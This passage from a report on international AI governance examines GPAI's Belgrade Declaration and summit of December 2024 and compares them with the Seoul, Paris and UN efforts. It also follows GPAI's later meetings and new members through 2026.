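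Even so, the meeting gave a clearer indication than the Belgrade Council of where new members might come from. Four of the seven interested countries are in Africa or Asia, whereas the merger had brought in mostly European countries.

### The Paris AI Action Summit, 10 and 11 February 2025

France and India chaired the Paris summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries and, by the French ministry's count, 28 heads of state and government. The ministry's memo says France wanted to widen the discussion beyond risks, and economic benefit and inclusion dominated the summit. France announced more than EUR 109 billion of infrastructure investment in the country and helped launch Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial EUR 400 million.

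The main text was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French memo and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* both give 64. The extra four are probably international organisations. An early list, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), also named the OECD, the UN, UNESCO and GPAI, under its French initials.

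Of GPAI's 44 member countries, 36 signed the Paris statement. The other eight were Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Israel, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these, all but Costa Rica and Iceland, had a head of delegation at the Belgrade Council, where GPAI recorded that all delegations supported the Belgrade declaration. Absence from the Paris list does not prove refusal, since a government may not have taken part, but there is evidence that the United States and the United Kingdom chose not to sign.

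The wording may have played some part. Both texts cover jobs, the environment, intellectual property and gender, so none of these subjects was new to either government. But the Paris statement goes further. It calls for "avoiding market concentration" and for narrowing inequalities between countries, and it reaffirms a commitment to set up the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. It also cites UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the Belgrade Council had left out because members did not agree on it. The GPAI text begins by reaffirming "values of democracy", while the Paris statement, which China signed, does not mention democracy.

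For the United States, the change of government is the more likely explanation. The Belgrade Council met a month after the presidential election, while the Biden administration was still in office. By the Paris summit, Donald Trump had been president for three weeks. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against "excessive regulation" of AI.

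This cannot explain the British decision, because Keir Starmer's government was in office for both meetings. His spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The government also complained that the statement was too thin on global governance and the challenge AI poses to national security. That is fair, but the Belgrade Declaration was hardly stronger on either point.

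*The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a commentary from ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, suggests that Britain cared more about its relationship with Washington than about the text. This is speculation, though it fits the timing better than the official reasons do. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, saw a broader shift by Britain and the United States from leading talks on AI safety to putting national security and domestic law first. The level of the meetings probably mattered too. Governments could agree to a little-noticed declaration in Belgrade with almost no political consequences, whereas signing in Paris would have been a public act by their leaders.

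The Paris summit addressed severe risk less fully than Seoul had. Its statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments, but did not mention biological weapons, loss of human oversight or the thresholds for which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. The OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a panel on thresholds on 7 February, at a scientific conference before the summit.

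The Paris statement's list of existing initiatives also left out GPAI, although it included the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The Seoul leaders had named GPAI nine months earlier. France still promoted GPAI elsewhere. Its foreign ministry's memo of May 2025 names GPAI and the UN as the existing formats around which to organise international governance.

### Belgrade beside the other three

| | Seoul, May 2024 | UN report, September 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
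|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 countries and the EU backed the leaders' text; 27 and the EU backed the ministers' | 39 experts from 33 countries | 36 of 44 member countries, the EU and five organisations at the Council | More than 100 countries represented; 58 signed, with the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Output | Two government texts; separate company commitments | Seven recommendations | One declaration | One statement; new funds and coalitions |
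| Legal force | Not binding | Advice only | Not binding | Not binding |
| Severe risk | Names weapons and loss of oversight; plans thresholds | Proposes scientific reports and sharing of incidents | "Identifying and mitigating risks", without detail | Refers back to Bletchley and Seoul |
| China's part | In neither government text | Governments did not sign | Not a member of GPAI | Signed |

By late 2026 the UN had put both of its advisory body's main ideas into practice. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states entitled to take part on equal terms. The 40-member scientific panel presented its first report there, and its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The United States took part at working level.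 A second dialogue, the last the General Assembly has authorised so far, will be held in New York in May 2027.

The summit series that includes Seoul and Paris continued in New Delhi in February 2026 and is due to be held in Geneva in 2027. China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. GPAI has grown from 44 to 46 countries since Belgrade, and its Council met again in February 2026.

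## Assessments of the summit and what followed in GPAI, December 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the published praise for the Belgrade summit came from its organisers, member governments and participants. The only independent assessment found was a June 2025 report for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, which criticises Serbia as GPAI's chair rather than the summit itself. Later events are a better test of the host's claims, and the results are mixed. In February 2026 GPAI ministers cited the Belgrade Declaration as a guide and welcomed two new members. But there is no evidence that members adopted the "Bratislava Declaration" that Slovakia had planned for November 2025.

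### The host's verdict

According to Tanjug, Jelena Begović, who had chaired the Council, told reporters the same afternoon that Serbia had "absolutely received praise and great support" from every country and international organisation present. In remarks published by the Government of Serbia, she called the summit an important diplomatic, scientific and technological event. Three weeks later, Tanjug's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on AI officially adopted* (2024) reported that she considered the declaration's adoption a major diplomatic success and thought the number of countries involved gave the agreement "weight and value".

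She was right that everyone supported the declaration, but it was a short, non-binding text that mostly restated earlier commitments, so supporting it required very little of governments. According to GPAI's summary record, delegations welcomed the declaration, but the record does not include any delegation's opinion of the summit.

Tanjug also described the summit as the largest international event in Serbia since 2021, when Belgrade hosted a conference for the 60th anniversary of the Non-Aligned Movement. The Serbian Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation had made the same claim in similar words a day earlier, so Tanjug was probably repeating it. Neither gave attendance figures for other events, and the ministry made the claim on the opening day, before a final count was possible. The claim may well be true, but it concerns the size of the public conference and has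 little bearing on the importance of a Council meeting that lasted two and a half hours.

A year later, *Deepening global recognition* (Badža, 2025), an opinion piece on the technology site Dataconomy, gave the summit more than 1,500 participants and 148 delegates. Officials had reported 1,000 and 130 at the time. The piece does not explain the higher figures, and it dates the summit a year too early. Badža writes of "our commitment" to AI investment, as if speaking for the Serbian state, but the piece does not identify Badža's role.

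Badža also calls the declaration "a pioneering document". That description is hard to defend, because the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists three earlier GPAI declarations, the first from November 2022.

### Other governments and participants

Australia's Department of Industry wrote that support for the declaration would "make sure the benefits of AI are shared across the globe", an ambitious claim for a two-page document with no funding attached. Its more modest reason was that Australia wanted a credible international evidence base for AI policy and saw GPAI as a way to get one. The department listed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the UN's Global Digital Compact alongside GPAI, and did not suggest that Belgrade mattered more than any of them.

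As the next host, Slovakia had its own interest in the summit's success. Galjuš reports in *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance* that Ivan Ivančin, the Slovak state secretary, spoke of Slovakia's ambition to keep a leading role in managing AI globally, but quotes no praise or criticism of the summit from him. India's Jitin Prasada also addressed the Council as the outgoing chair's representative, but the summary record does not include his remarks.

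French, Canadian and British diplomats spoke on 4 December at a panel run by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which had helped Serbia to organise the summit. According to UNDP's *The Role of International Cooperation in the Responsible Use of AI* (2024), they talked about GPAI and about relations with Serbia, and the published remarks contain no verdict on the summit:

- Pierre Cochard, the French ambassador, said that France and Serbia had the same approach to AI and could work together on regulating it. He traced this to bilateral agreements since 2023 and to President Macron's visit in August 2024.
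- Michelle Cameron, the Canadian ambassador, said that countries could only ensure the ethical use of AI worldwide by working together "through forums such as GPAI".
- Dominic Otway, Britain's deputy ambassador, called the cooperation that Britain promotes through GPAI the only effective way to govern AI.

Cameron and Otway endorsed GPAI as an organization, but diplomats speaking at a GPAI event were unlikely to do otherwise.

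Participants who wrote about the summit were also positive, but brief. A notice of 16 December 2024 from Florida Atlantic University, whose professor Borko Furht spoke there, called it "a prestigious event" because of its high-ranking guests. Most of the notice reproduces GPAI publicity, which the organisers may have written before the summit, since it refers to a "planned signing" of the declaration. If so, its naming of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as an attendee is weak evidence that he came. *Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024 held*, by the Serbian ITS Association, a transport technology group that took part in a session on autonomous vehicles, called the discussions "extremely interesting". Both comments were about the public conference. Searches found no published view of the summit from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group.

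### Independent assessments

Independent comment on the summit is scarce. Searches for the summit alongside the names of N1, Danas, Balkan Insight and its publisher BIRN, all news organisations free of government influence, found no assessment of it. Nor did a search naming the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group. Such searches can easily miss articles, so an assessment may exist. The trade press coverage that came up was descriptive. Energetski portal, for example, summarised a panel on governments' role in innovation, at which Begović argued for investment in research and development.

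In *Deep Down in the Stack*, a German Marshall Fund report on Chinese technology in Serbia, Jagtiani (2025) argues that chairing GPAI gave Serbia a global platform, but that reports of biometric surveillance (mainly cameras linked to facial recognition software) and "shrinking space for civil society" undermined its position. Jagtiani concludes that if Serbia wanted to be a leading AI power in its region, it should use the chair to promote democratic AI and protect its own citizens from such surveillance.

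The Chinese company Huawei is a partner in "safe city" camera projects in Belgrade, Niš and Novi Sad. Jagtiani cites a finding by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German foundation, that by early 2021 Belgrade was on course to become the first European capital with biometric cameras covering almost all its public spaces. The Serbian government tried to legalise biometric surveillance in 2021 and again in 2022. Jagtiani also cites Amnesty International's 2024 finding that Serbian police had installed spyware on an independent journalist's phone.

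Serbia's best reply is that the government withdrew both bills after public debate and that Serbian law still prohibits biometric surveillance of public spaces. Much of the evidence on cameras also concerns their capabilities rather than confirmed use of facial recognition. Some caution about the source is reasonable too, because the programme that published the report exists to help democracies win a technology competition with autocracies, and its Belgrade interviews were with people from civil society in the summer of 2024, before the summit. None of this affects the spyware finding, which is hard to reconcile with a leading role in a body founded on human rights.

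Badža's article is the fullest public defence of Serbia's role. It cites national ethics guidelines, the teaching of AI in schools and American investment, but does not address surveillance. It names Oracle and IBM as commercial users of the state data centre in Kragujevac but leaves out Huawei, which Jagtiani lists as a tenant.

The two also differ on Serbia's AI strategy for 2025–2030. Badža presents it as complying with the Belgrade Declaration's principles. But the government announced the strategy on 10 January 2025, only 15 days after announcing that GPAI had adopted the declaration, so officials must have written most of the strategy beforehand. Andrijana Ristić of the SHARE Foundation, whom Jagtiani cites, noted that the strategy concentrates on developing AI and treats risk as a background concern. Even for high-risk public-sector systems, it provides only for "consideration" of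 an impact assessment.

None of this is a judgment of GPAI itself. Brookings did assess GPAI in a 2024 essay and expected the merger to solve its earlier troubles, but the essay came too early to cover the Belgrade summit. The merged body's record since then gives some idea of whether Brookings was right.

### The Bratislava plan

Begović closed the GPAI Council meeting in Belgrade by announcing that Slovakia would host the next one in Bratislava at the end of 2025.

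By May 2025, Slovakia had set out its plan in a note to other EU governments, published as the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025). Slovakia wrote that it would host the summit after completing the necessary procedures in GPAI and the OECD. Ministers would hold a Council meeting and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" with directions for GPAI's work in 2026. The first day would cover computing power, energy, data and open-source AI, and the second would cover investment, safety, agriculture, jobs and ways to share the benefits of AI with developing countries.

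The event in Bratislava that week was a different one, at least in name. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a Bratislava AI Forum from 24 to 26 November that marked 25 years of Slovak membership of the OECD. It had three parts: a "High-Level Summit on AI", a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Ščepánová (2025), in *BratislavAI Forum 2025*, names Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD as the organisers and reports participants from more than 40 countries. In Belgrade, the investment and digital ministry had represented Slovakia. Neither account mentions GPAI.

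It is unclear whether the GPAI Council met during the forum. An English-language search found no report of a meeting, cancellation or postponement. Slovak-language sources may have the answer.

The OECD's list of GPAI declarations, as of June 2026, ends with Belgrade, which is good evidence that ministers adopted no declaration in Bratislava. It is weaker evidence that they did not meet there, because the list also omits the February 2026 Council meeting in New Delhi. The OECD's account of the New Delhi meeting mentions the gatherings of July and December 2024 but not Bratislava. It seems more likely than not that no Council met in Bratislava. If so, more than 14 months passed between Council meetings, which members had expected to hold about once a year, although ministers did meet informally in Paris in February 2025.

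### The Council in New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next confirmed Council on 20 February 2026, alongside its AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Bae Kyunghoon, Korea's deputy prime minister, co-chaired it. Like India and Slovakia in 2024 and Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, Singapore and Korea paired a country outside the OECD with a member. This suggests that members took "equal footing" seriously, at least when choosing chairs.

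The main evidence that the Belgrade Declaration had a lasting effect is the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). It reports that ministers praised GPAI for connecting research and policy, "guided by the 2024 GPAI Belgrade Declaration", and noted GPAI's "growing relevance and influence". These are members' opinions of their own organisation, and the account does not explain how the declaration guided the work.

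The table roughly compares the projects that the ministers discussed with the subjects that the Belgrade Declaration had listed for further analysis and with Slovakia's plan for Bratislava.

| Subject | Belgrade Declaration, December 2024 | Plan for Bratislava, May 2025 | Key projects in New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data governance and privacy | Yes | Data as an input to AI | – |
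| Intellectual property | Yes | – | – |
| Risk and safety | Yes | Yes | Tools for trustworthy AI; company reporting |
| Environment | Yes | Energy and cooling | – |
| Agriculture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biotechnology | Yes | – | – |
| Global divides | Yes | Yes | Policy toolkit for countries worldwide |
| Computing capacity | – | Yes | New live data |
| Investment in AI | – | Yes | New live data |
| Agentic AI | – | – | Yes |

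Only three of the eight Belgrade subjects clearly appear among the key projects of 2026. Work on the others may have continued, since the OECD's account covers only priorities. The 2026 projects also include computing capacity and investment, which were not on the Belgrade list but had been on Slovakia's agenda, so some of the Bratislava plan seems to have survived without a declaration. Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, was on neither earlier list.

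Some of the work originated outside Belgrade. The company reporting, for example, is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under the G7 in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The declaration was probably more useful as a general mandate than as a work plan.

### Malta and Saudi Arabia

GPAI's first new members since the merger joined in the same month. Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced on 13 February that GPAI had accepted the country's application (*Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). The minister, Silvio Schembri, expected membership to give Malta access to international expertise and a part in shaping AI's future, and to benefit local businesses and start-ups. Malta had publicly expressed interest in joining a year earlier, in Paris.

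Saudi Arabia was not among the seven countries that came forward in Paris. *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab country to join GPAI* (Gad, 2026) reported that Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, head of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, announced the country's entry at the AI Impact Summit. Arab News, drawing on the state news agency, reported in *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) that the country would help shape international standards and expected membership to attract investment.

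Saudi Arabia is the more difficult case because GPAI requires members to advance responsible AI "grounded in human rights". OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* states that countries must keep meeting this requirement after they join, but does not describe how GPAI checks that they do. The Belgrade Declaration also reaffirms the "values of democracy", and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy.

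New members need the consensus of existing ones, so no government can have maintained an objection. The existing members' reasons for agreeing do not seem to be public. Gad reports that the Saudi case included a claim to rank third in the world in the OECD's AI observatory, which Al-Ghamdi linked to the number of Saudi contributions. This shows an active interest in AI policy, but the number of contributions is little evidence of the country's human rights record. A defender of the decision could reply that the condition concerns a country's work on AI, not its form of government, and that GPAI cannot become global by admitting only democracies. However, the New Delhi Council described enlargement as resting on "shared values".

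A single search for criticism of Saudi Arabia's accession found no statement from a human rights group, but it may have missed objections.

The two accessions did little to correct GPAI's geographical imbalance. EU countries made up half the membership both before (22 of 44) and after (23 of 46), and Senegal is still the only African member. The Belgrade Declaration had looked forward to welcoming "developing and emerging economies", but both newcomers are high-income countries, though some definitions count Saudi Arabia as an emerging economy. Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda, which in Paris had also expressed interest in joining, would have fitted the aim better.

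### The rest of 2026

The OECD still counted 46 member countries in September 2026. A news search covering the months up to December found no further accessions or Council meetings.

On 16 July that year, two GPAI members, Serbia and Brazil, were among the 29 founding signatories of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). GPAI's published entry conditions do not prevent members from joining other organisations. Signing was consistent with Serbia's earlier policy. Jagtiani notes that President Xi Jinping had offered closer cooperation on AI during a visit to Belgrade in May 2024, seven months before the GPAI summit.
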